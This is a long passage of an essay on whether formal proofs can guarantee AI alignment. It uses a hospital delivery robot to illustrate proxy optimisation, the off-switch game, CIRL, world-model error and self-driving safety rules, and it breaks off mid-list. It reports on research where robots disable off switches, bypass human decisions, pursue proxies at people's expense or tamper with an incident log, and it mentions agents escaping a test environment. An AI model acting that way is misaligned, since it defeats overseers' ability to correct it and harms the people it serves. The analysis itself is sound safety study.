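The theorem about transition probabilities matters most for proofs because it connects two premises that look independent. If the world model is wrong about the corridors where the robot watched the nurse, the value model may be wrong too. The learner can also be mistaken about which options she had, since perhaps she took the long route because the other door was locked. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions earlier research in which such mistakes were sometimes catastrophic.

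### What happens to the things a specification leaves out

The hospital could instead reward the robot for the things it can measure and hope that the things it can't measure also turn out well. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when this goes wrong. In its model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point a robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The robot maximises a *proxy*, a reward function that depends on only some of the attributes.

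If the process settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could still exchange some of it for more of what the proxy counts. This isn't always bad for people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns the condition that, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that the omitted attribute can fall low enough.

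Suppose people care about deliveries (d) and quiet on the ward (q), where d + q can be at most 10. Their utility is d − 2^(−q), so the harm from noise doubles each time q falls by 1. The robot maximises only d.

| Deliveries | Quiet | Utility for people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.97 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 11 | −1 | 9 |
| 14 | −4 | −2 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,014 + 10 = −1,004 |

At first the robot makes people better off, so a short trial would look like a success. If quiet could not fall below −1, the robot would stop when people's utility was 9, close to the maximum of about 9.1. The disaster also depends on the compactness condition. If people would always accept one more delivery in exchange for one unit of quiet, their utility would be d + q, which would stay at 10 however much quiet the robot traded for deliveries, as long as it wasted nothing.

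This is a formal version of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have distinguished four mechanisms behind it. In the ward, the connection between deliveries and welfare holds in ordinary conditions but breaks down at the extremes. A verifier could correctly certify that the robot delivers as much as possible, even if the patients get no sleep.

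Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by doing more. "At least ten deliveries" would qualify, unlike "as many deliveries as possible". This removes the incentive to bring about the case in the last row of the table, but that case still satisfies the rule, so the proof doesn't exclude it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. The robot could keep all the omitted attributes constant, which is hard to arrange when nobody has a list of them. Or people could revise the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot may do anything that increases the proxy, however wasteful, they prove that the plan with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately, which again leaves a motionless robot and a gain of zero. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly, people can do better by rewarding the attributes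 that currently matter most and revising that choice before the robot has gone too far. All of this requires a robot that lets people change its objective or switch it off.

### The off-switch game

A robot that is certain of its objective has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show how uncertainty can remove this reason. A robot is considering an action, say a shortcut through the ward, whose value to a human is U. The robot doesn't know U but has a probability distribution over it, and its goal is to maximise the human's utility. It has three choices:

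- It can act at once and bypass the human. The expected value is E[U].
- It can switch itself off. The value is 0.
- It can propose the action and wait while the human allows it or switches the robot off.

If the human knows U and decides rationally, she allows the action when U is positive and otherwise gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.7 to U = 10 and 0.3 to U = −20. Acting is worth 7 − 6 = 1, and waiting is worth 7 + 0 = 7.

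This is a small alignment proof, and one of its premises is a model of the human. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e,

which is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. A robot this unsure should defer to almost anyone who does better than a coin toss. But if it gives U = 10 a probability of 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. It now defers only if e is below about 0.02, so it will bypass a nurse who is wrong one time in 20.

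Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how fast π rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot does better by waiting if it is unsure and her decisions respond strongly to what is at stake. Sometimes a robot is right not to wait. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

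A robot that is confident and wrong is a more serious problem. If it is certain that U is 10, it expects to gain nothing by waiting for the human's decision, and any chance that she will err makes bypassing her strictly better by its estimate, even if the true value is −20. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examined several models of imperfectly rational humans and again found that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

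*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances. Only the human knows which value the risky action has. With probability 0.1, a sign error in the robot's programming makes it count the −50 as +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action and ignores an instruction to shut down. The human therefore loses 50 points in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. She can never win more than 2 points, so her expected score is negative whatever she does.

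If the engineers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, she can expect to gain 0.9 points. But if the robot can avoid the place where the instruction works, it will, and she can again expect a loss. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because the robot then shuts down even when it is working properly.

All of this is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button for when other safeguards have failed, so a guarantee that assumes a correct prior and reward function can't replace the button. He would rather rely on weaker assumptions, such as that one small verified module works. I find no good answer to this in the original paper on the game, which leaves errors in the model to future work.

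Even a robot without the fault in Carey's robot may resist shutdown if it knows things the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each side can have private information, and the best strategy for a robot helping a perfectly rational human sometimes includes avoiding shutdown. For example, if a robot knows a medicine is urgent and the nurse doesn't, it may help her more by carrying on. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can even make the robot defer less. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that are together enough for such a robot to defer properly on shutdown, including that the robot knows what the human has observed and that she never requests shutdown when carrying on would be better.

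Another approach is to derive obedience from a ranked list of separate rewards, in which safety always comes before the task, instead of from a single reward function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes this and proves that no single reward function satisfies all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class, which includes chances to tamper with the reward.

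### Teaching a robot what one wants

The off-switch game is a special case of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed as a formal definition of the value alignment problem. A human and a robot play a game with a shared reward function that depends on a parameter θ. Only the human knows θ, but both know the probability distribution it is drawn from. The robot should try to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them as its own. For example, if she wants coffee, it should try to get her coffee, not want coffee for itself.

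In the paper's example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and the true value is 0.52. If the human ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, so it doesn't model this kind of teaching.

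Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its current probabilities for θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and dropped the assumption that the human is rational. The robot still needs some model of how her actions depend on θ, and she can't teach it what she wants if no value of θ describes that. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that one could verify within such a game that an AI is provably beneficial to the human, but add that many problems of reward learning remain.

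### What counts as harm

People who write specifications by hand don't have to infer anything from behaviour, but they do have to define their terms. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos et al., 2025) reviews 172 papers and finds that researchers define even "value alignment" in very different ways, or not at all. It also notes that guidelines for AI often state values so generally that developers have to interpret them.

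The most important of these terms for safety is probably "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues call it vague, because people disagree about borderline cases. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can also depend on many facts about the world. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

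Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a formal definition of harm in 2022. Roughly, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than some default level, and an alternative action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the robot brings a painkiller 20 minutes late, and the delay causes pain that a punctual delivery would have prevented. The robot has harmed the patient if the default is the condition of a patient who gets the medicine on time, but not if the default is the condition of a patient who gets no medicine.

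The motionless robot is therefore harmless only by the second standard. The definition is useful because it shows exactly what people disagree about, but someone still has to choose the default.

### Whose values?

A hospital also has many patients, and their preferences may not combine into a single ranking. Suppose three wards rank speed, quiet and privacy as follows:

| Ward | First | Second | Third |
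|---|---|---|---|
| A | Speed | Quiet | Privacy |
| B | Quiet | Privacy | Speed |
| C | Privacy | Speed | Quiet |

Suppose two out of three wards prefer speed to quiet, two prefer quiet to privacy, and two prefer privacy to speed. No reward function can represent these majorities, because it would have to score speed above quiet, quiet above privacy, and privacy above speed. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. In 2018 Peter Eckersley used related impossibility theorems, mainly about comparing populations of different sizes, to argue against giving AI systems rigid objective functions. He thought a system should always remain somewhat uncertain about its objective. The off-switch game gives a separate reason for keeping that uncertainty.

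In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) assume that a society broadly agrees on what each value means but contains groups that weigh the values differently, so they don't look for a single ranking. Their method learns the shared meanings and sorts people into groups, balancing how well it represents individuals against how distinct the groups are. They tried it on data about choices between train journeys. Travellers can each get a different recommendation, but a robot in a shared corridor has to behave the same way for everyone there, even if one group wants it to be fast and another wants it to be quiet.

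Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences are the right target. They argue that an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role and have been negotiated by the people affected. A hospital porter, for example, needs to know what porters should and shouldn't do, but not everything a patient wants from life. Most of the theorems about learning rewards don't apply to this approach, because people can state such norms directly, and it suits the methods for checking norms. People can still disagree about the norms, however. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) lists four remaining difficulties: who may choose the values, which values to include, how to allow for values that change, and how to encode values with all their exceptions.

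They conclude that full alignment is impossible, and that designers should instead ensure that the remaining risk of harm is limited, justified and open to revision. They compare this with a playground, where a child may always fall, but the builders can make sure that nobody falls far or lands on something hard. If they are right, nobody can prove complete alignment, but proofs of narrower properties could still help to establish that the remaining risk is limited.

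### Narrower specifications and public choice

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept this. Ammann says that the approach specifies only which states are unacceptable in a particular setting, a much smaller task than capturing human preferences as a whole. The specification can also apply to the whole system instead of its parts. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to formalise than correct recognition of a pedestrian, which nobody can define formally.

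A specification can also be *conservative*, meaning sufficient for safety but not necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues mention, for example, a requirement that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. Such rules exclude many harms that nobody has thought of, but they also exclude useful behaviour, and the strictest of them would again keep the robot in its dock.

Designers who can't agree on one specification can use several, with a probability for each. Suppose the hospital gives a probability of 0.8 to the view that only real impacts count as collisions, and 0.2 to the view that brushing against a slipper counts too. The chance of a violation per shift is 0.005 under the first view and, say, 0.04 under the second. The average is 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.012, so the long route no longer meets the limit of 0.01. The hospital has to slow the robot down or decide what counts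 as a collision. Using several specifications protects against known disagreements, but not against a blocked doorway if none of the specifications mentions doorways. Similarly, the robot in the off-switch game can't allow for a possibility to which it gives no probability.

AI tools could help find such gaps, for example by generating situations in which two candidate specifications give different results. People would then have to decide which result is right. The collective deliberation that Dalrymple and colleagues call for works best with rules that people can read. Patients and staff can argue about whether 0.01 is too high or whether a slipper counts, but not about the details of a learned reward function stored in a neural network, which usually nobody can interpret.

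## The world model: does the proof cover what happens outside it?

Suppose that patients and staff have agreed on what counts as a collision and accept the limit of 0.01 per shift. The hospital's proof still relies on the engineers' figure of 0.00005 for the chance of a collision on a long trip. If the corridors are busier than the engineers thought and the true chance is 0.0002, the chance of at least one collision in 100 trips is

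1 − 0.9998^100 ≈ 0.02,

which is twice the limit. The proof is still valid, and a sound verifier would still accept it, because it is about a hospital where the chance is 0.00005. But the hospital's guarantee to its patients is false.

### A range instead of a number

The engineers can guard against a wrong figure by not committing to one. Suppose they only assume that the chance lies somewhere between 0 and 0.0001, and prove the limit for every value in that range. The worst case is 0.0001, which gives

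1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.00995.

The limit therefore holds in every one of a family of possible hospitals, and it holds in the real hospital if that hospital belongs to the family. The chance can change from trip to trip, as long as it never exceeds 0.0001, whatever happened on the earlier trips.

This is an over-approximation, and its drawback is that the robot also has to behave well in hospitals that don't exist. The robot could take the short route five times a shift under the single figure of 0.00005, but under the range, even one short trip raises the worst case to about 0.0108, so it can't take any.

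| Assumed collision chance on a long trip | Worst case for 100 long trips | What the robot may do in a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.00005 | 0.005 | 100 trips, up to five of them short |
| 0 to 0.0001 | 0.00995 | 100 trips, all long |
| 0 to 0.0002 | 0.02 | 50 trips, all long |
| 0 to 0.001 | 0.095 | 10 trips, all long |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | Stay in its dock |

The assumption in the last row can't be false, but it makes the robot useless. The engineers need a range wide enough to include the real hospital and narrow enough to let the robot work, and such a range may not exist.

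A wider range also helps only with quantities already in the model. The hospital's model has two routes. If the robot can use a goods lift that nobody thought of, no range for the long route covers what happens in the lift. In Kang and Kim's example, the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 also left by a route the engineers had not anticipated.

### How often the model may be wrong

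Engineers can estimate how often the model fails instead of widening it. They can then use the bound (1 − ε)^n from Dalrymple and colleagues, where ε is the chance of a model failure per step and n is the number of steps. With ε = 0.0001, the guarantee has a 0.99 chance of holding for one shift of 100 trips, but only a 0.37 chance of holding for 100 shifts, or 10,000 trips. A 0.99 chance over 10,000 trips would require an ε of about one in a million.

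The formula also requires that ε limit the chance of failure on each trip *given that the model has held so far*. Suppose the model is certain to fail on exactly one of the 10,000 trips, with each trip equally likely. The chance of failure on any given trip is 0.0001, but the chance of getting through all of them without a failure is 0, not 0.37. Without the condition, the engineers can only be sure of a chance of at least 1 − nε, which is close to the formula's result for 100 trips but is 0 for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues offer the bound only as a very simple example, so this is no great fault in their paper, but anyone who used it would have to check that the condition holds.

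Justifying a value for ε is harder. To be 95% confident from testing that the model fails on at most one trip in a million, the hospital would need about three million trips without a failure. At three shifts a day, that would take 27 years.

Cars have the same problem on a larger scale. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. They think society will want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing that a car is that safe through test driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles.

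Engineers can shorten the tests by splitting the system into parts that fail independently. If two sensors each miss an object once in 30,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both miss it about once in a billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hope to use redundant sensors in this way to validate a car's sensing with around 100,000 hours of recorded driving. But independence is another claim about the world, and it can be false, because thick fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

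They also show that ε depends on what the agent does. Suppose engineers have tested a traffic simulator with one driving policy and found that its accident rate matches the real one almost exactly. They then install a new policy that, once in 100 million cases, makes an odd movement that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include this confusion, because the old policy never caused any. Its accuracy with the old policy is then no evidence that it is accurate with the new one.

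This is especially a problem for an agent that searches for the best plan, because if it compares many plans by their predicted results, it will tend to pick ones whose predictions are too optimistic. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that it has rarely used and that looks safe in its model, but forklifts drive there. The model may be wrong about this trip even if it is right about 99.99% of the robot's past trips.

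One remedy is to write the model's limits into the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for models based on physics, where the proof must also show that the system never leaves the conditions in which the theory is known to be accurate. In the warehouse, the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified, and the robot would have to stay out until someone had collected data there. This covers places the engineers know they haven't studied, but it doesn't help if the traffic changes in a corridor they have studied.

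### Accurate without being exact

Andrew Dickson doubts that any of this can produce a strong guarantee about the physical world, partly because proofs are about symbols. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had formally verified its software, but he points out that the guarantee covered only the program's internal design, not the physical process of landing, a short circuit or a defective transistor. Nora Ammann quotes the passage in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

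Ammann agrees that a guarantee is always about a model, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might only give an upper limit of 50 degrees for a machine's temperature. If that limit is right, engineers can safely use it in a proof. Similarly, someone could try to prove that a lander slows down in time for every wind speed up to some maximum and every air density within some range. That would be a theorem about landing, though it would still depend on the Martian weather staying within those limits.

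So Dickson is right about what the Perseverance proof covered, but the example doesn't show that proofs can't cover more. It does show how much work is left after the software is correct. (Whether the computer on board matches its description is a separate matter, which belongs to the machine that runs the code.)

He also objects that the most serious threats are too complex to model, mainly because they involve people. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They propose listing what a person might do and requiring the guarantee to hold for every possibility on the list, an approach called *nondeterminism*.

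In the hospital, the list might include walking in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. If the robot needs one second to stop, it has to keep 2 metres away from everyone, plus its own stopping distance. Nobody has to predict where a nurse wants to go. But nurses sometimes run, and if the list includes running at 6 metres per second, the robot has to keep more than 6 metres away and will hardly ever move in a busy corridor.

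Bodies have a top speed, but a limit for minds is much harder to find, which matters if the danger is an AI that manipulates people. One reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits, N, can do a person serious psychological harm. If each answer from the AI conveys at most one bit, people could safely use it N times. This is an over-approximation, but as the second reader admitted, nobody knows a good value for N. An AI might also leak information through other channels, such as how long it takes to answer. An ordinary page of English contains thousands of bits, so the rule would probably exclude any useful conversation.

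Dickson's third objection is that a proof about the physical world needs detailed data about its initial state, which people usually can't collect. Ammann answers that this is true only of deterministic models, which predict a single future from a single starting point. A model that allows for chance or for a set of possibilities can start from a set of possible initial states. The hospital's proof therefore doesn't require data on where every patient is at the start of the shift.

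This is a good answer for the robot, but it depends on small differences growing slowly. If an uncertainty of one centimetre doubles every second, it exceeds ten metres after ten seconds. The set of possible futures soon includes nearly everything, so the verifier can't rule out much. Ammann herself restricts the approach to well-understood fields that chaos doesn't dominate.

Her replies therefore show that, despite Dickson's objections, proofs about the physical world are possible in principle, but not that the bounds will be useful where the stakes are highest. That depends on whether something limits what can happen in the world. Physics limits how fast a nurse can run, which may be enough for a robot that can drive slowly, but nobody has found a comparable limit on what a clever argument can make people do.

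### Cars that assume how other drivers behave

Road traffic lies between the two, since cars obey physics but people drive them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of driving rules with a proof that a car following them won't cause an accident.

Their specification requires that the car never cause an accident and that it be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. This is their interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when they might harm others. They don't try to prove that the car will never be in an accident, because it would have to stay parked to guarantee that. On a busy motorway, a car with others on every side can't stop one of them from swerving into it.

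The simplest rule is about following another car on a single lane. The rear car must leave enough room to stop even if the front car brakes hard without warning. The minimum gap is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or 0 if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time it may still be accelerating, at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the hardest braking that it expects from the front car. The terms with a plus sign add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the term with a minus sign is the distance the front car covers.

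If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has a time ρ to react, and must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. When the gap first becomes too small, it is still just large enough for this response to prevent a collision. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small again, so by induction the proof covers a trip of any length.

The result depends on B. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is one second, a is 2 m/s² and b is 5 m/s².

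| Hardest braking expected from the front car (B) | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 44.4 m |
| 10 m/s² | 49.4 m |
| No limit | 69.4 m |

If the rear car assumes a maximum of 8 and the front car brakes at 10, the gap can be 5 metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the proof then breaks and there might be an accident. With no limit on B, the rear car has to treat the front car as if it were standing still. In this example, a lane would then carry about a third fewer cars if each were 5 metres long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this option because traffic could no longer flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for ice or snow.

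These numbers are fairly encouraging. Ordinary tyres can't brake much harder than 10 m/s² on a dry road, so in this example only 5 metres of extra following distance covers nearly everything the front car can do, short of hitting something. The bound is useful because the physical limit on braking isn't far from normal behaviour. No such limit applies to when other drivers will give way, so that part of the proof depends on the assumption that people behave reasonably. There would be no accidents if all road users kept to the assumptions and responded properly, but some, such as drunk drivers, don't.

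Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, values the approach for breaking safety down into concrete conditions that people can check. That seems right, because a court or regulator can determine whether the front car braked harder than the agreed limit much more easily than whether a neural network drives safely. But this also means that the guarantee is partly about blame, and it doesn't protect a passenger who is hurt because another driver broke the assumptions.

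### Noticing when the model has failed

Guaranteed safe AI includes a monitor and a backup controller in case the world model fails after the proof is finished. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) shows how engineers can build such a monitor for cars. It contains a machine-checked proof of a rule for how one car follows another, and it derives monitors from the same formal model to measure how well the behaviour of simulated cars agrees with that model. Because the simulation is itself a model, the test doesn't yet compare the formal model with behaviour on real roads.

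A monitor is useful only if it detects the problem before someone gets hurt. With a true collision chance of 0.0002 per trip, the hospital robot has one collision in 5,000 trips on average, or one in 50 shifts. A monitor that only counts collisions will probably detect the problem too late, so it needs to track a more frequent warning sign. If the model predicts that someone will come within half a metre of the robot on about 10 trips per shift, and in the busier corridors this happens on 40, a single shift is enough to show that the model is wrong.

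This assumes that close encounters and collisions rise together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt a similar assumption about cars. Developers often report how rarely a human safety driver had to take over, as evidence of how rarely the car would crash. But the relation between near-accidents and accidents probably doesn't hold in the rare, difficult cases, which are the ones that matter.

The backup also needs a world model. A wet floor makes the robot's emergency brakes less effective too, so the proof that it can always stop in time may fail along with the rest. But the hospital now only has to be right about how quickly the monitor detects trouble and how quickly the robot stops, rather than about everything that happens in the corridors during a shift. Engineers can test these narrower claims on a wet floor.

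*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes correcting for the world model's errors instead of switching the system off. It studies robots with a *safety filter*, which uses a learned world model to decide which actions are safe. Errors in the model can make the filter reject safe actions or, more dangerously, allow unsafe ones. The method estimates the model's prediction error from observations during operation and adjusts the safety judgement to compensate. This should work best when errors persist, because an estimate based on past observations will lag behind a sudden change.

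### Several theories at once

Another way to prepare for a wrong model is to keep several and rely on the more pessimistic ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out when this gives a guarantee. The paper compares the method to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which one. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one who is right may be outvoted. If the committee instead always accepts the highest estimate any member gives, it can't underestimate the danger.

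In practice, some theories fit the data better than others. Suppose the hospital has three theories about the long route and has used its data to calculate how probable each is.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Collision chance per trip | Risk per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet corridors | 0.90 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Busy corridors | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 0.00995 |
| Building work | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

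The average risk, weighted by probability, is about 0.0057, so a robot that uses the average will set off, but if there is building work, the patients face a risk of 0.02. A robot that always acts on the worst theory, however improbable, would never set off, because someone can always invent a worse one.

Bengio and colleagues choose a rule in between. They rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays on the list if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. The robot then uses the highest risk on the list. With α = 0.01, all three theories stay, and the robot can't go. With α = 0.05, the building-work theory drops out, and the highest remaining risk is 0.00995, just within the limit.

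Let P be the probability that the true theory had before any data came in. By their theorem, if α is less than δ × P, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list however long the robot runs. While it is on the list, the highest risk can't be lower than the true risk. If the hospital initially gave each theory a probability of one third, the true theory stays on the list with probability at least 0.97 when α = 0.01, and at least 0.85 when α = 0.05.

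The theorem doesn't require independent samples, which matters because an agent's actions affect the data it sees. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent samples: given enough data, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm gives a safe upper bound. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, so a hospital couldn't tell when to start relying on it.

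All of this assumes that the true theory is one of the candidates. If the real danger is a forklift and no theory includes forklifts, the highest risk estimate on the list can be far too low. Including many more theories makes such a gap less likely, but it brings back the problem of the wide range. If a million theories start out equally probable, P is one in a million, and 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.00000005. Hardly any theory ever drops out, so the robot has to act on some of the most pessimistic ones. Bengio and colleagues hope that future versions can work with partial explanations, like the stories people tell each other about what might go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe everything.

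In a small game used to test the rule, an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. Its rewards depend on a hidden string of ten bits, so there are 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. With α close to 0, the rule blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. With values in between, the results were similar to those from averaging over the theories.

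These were favourable conditions, since the true theory was always on the list at the start. For 95% confidence in this game, α must be below about 0.00005, and at that level the rule presumably blocks nearly everything. The paper lists excessive caution as an open problem, along with errors in the neural networks that would have to estimate the probabilities in larger worlds. An agent might learn to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

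Data can also fail to separate two theories that differ only in what they count as harm. Suppose one theory predicts when patients are hurt and another predicts when the hospital's incident log records an injury. As long as the log is accurate, no observation can favour either theory. If the robot tampers with the log, the data will favour the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues note that with a small enough α, both theories are likely to stay on the list until the robot tampers with the log. If the theory about real harm also treats tampering as harmful, the robot can avoid it.

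### World models that machines learn

People can write down three theories about a corridor, but they can't write down a model of a whole city, so for larger settings an AI will have to learn much of the world model. Learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that better prediction alone won't solve this. A model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor. To support a safety claim, it also has to represent what would happen if visibility got worse while the car was driving, and at what point the original assumptions would no longer hold. Most current models don't represent these assumptions and limits.

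Delgrange proposes that agents learn simplified world models that a verifier can analyse, and keep checking those models while operating. Each agent would also learn to estimate the *abstraction error*, which measures how far the model's transitions and rewards can differ from the real ones. If the error grows in some part of the warehouse, the guarantee there weakens. The verifier can then block a risky change of policy or send the agent to collect more data.

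Parts of this exist. In *safe policy improvement*, for example, an agent keeps a set of models that fit its data and accepts a new policy only if that policy is certified as an improvement in all of them. But the methods with such guarantees need a lot of data and mostly work in small worlds. Current estimates of the abstraction error tend to be very conservative, and they often assume that the agent has already explored everywhere or that its data won't change. Delgrange presents the full system as a research agenda, not as something anyone has built.

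He also suggests using a language model to write the world model. When a robot finds a corridor blocked, the language model would describe the new situation as a short program, a model checker would test the program against the specification, and the language model would fix any faults. This could make formal models much easier to produce. But the checker can only test whether the program is consistent and satisfies the specification, not whether it describes the corridor accurately. The robot still has to inspect the corridor, preferably while moving slowly.

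There is no gap between the model and the world when the world is itself a program. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) builds worlds from states, actions and verified rules for what follows each action. The same code serves as the agent's environment and as the model it plans with, so the two can't differ. The paper covers only domains that people can specify in this way. Within them, a proof about the model is also a proof about the environment, which is a good reason to try alignment proofs on software first, but such a proof gives no assurance about physical settings such as a hospital corridor.

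*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) compares the safeguards of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, with those of robots. Roboticists distinguish an *inner* bound, which contains only safe situations but may leave some out, from an *outer* bound, which contains all the safe situations but may include dangerous ones. A system that stays within an inner bound is safe, although it may be too cautious. The paper notes that researchers have not yet systematically applied these methods to foundation models. So when a chatbot's filter allows an answer, nobody can usually tell which kind of bound the filter represents.

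## The agent model: does the system behave as the proof describes it?

Suppose the hospital has the right rule about collisions and the right figures for both routes. The proof still assumes that the robot takes the long route on every trip. If the robot turns into the ward on one trip in ten, perhaps because it is running late, the chance of at least one collision in a shift is

1 − 0.999^10 × 0.99995^90 ≈ 0.014,

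which is over the limit of 0.01. The theorem is still true, but it is about a different robot.

How hard it is to rule this out depends on what the proof treats as the agent.

| Agent in the proof | Example | What has to be true of the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Table of actions | The cart that balances a pole | It does what the table lists in every state |
| Program | Ethan's ethical reasoner | The machine runs this program and obeys it |
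| Trained network | A network that advises pilots | It has exactly these weights, and its inputs stay in the range the proof covers |
| Ideal optimiser | The robot in the off-switch game | It maximises the stated function without mistakes |
| Language model with tools and memory | A customer-service agent | The model, its instructions, its tools and its stored notes all match the description |

The ideal optimiser is the easiest of these models to reason about and the furthest from anything developers can build. For example, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check the obligations of the best policy for a reward function, but a trained drone may have learned a different policy.

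### A driver's test for values

An ideal optimiser's behaviour follows from its reward function, so anyone who knows the function can predict what the agent will do in untested situations. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) uses this to design a "driver's test", a short list of questions that can certify a robot's values.

They define alignment by results. Let V*(s) be the most reward that any policy can expect from state s, by the human's reward function, and let V(s) be what the robot's policy can expect by the same function. The robot is aligned to within ε if

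V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε in every state s,

and exactly aligned if ε is 0.

The test for exact alignment relies on two assumptions. The robot is *rational*, meaning that it only takes actions that are best by some reward function of its own. And both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features, such as minutes and collisions, so the robot and the human can differ only in the weights. The tester then builds the test as follows:

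1. Find the human's best policy.
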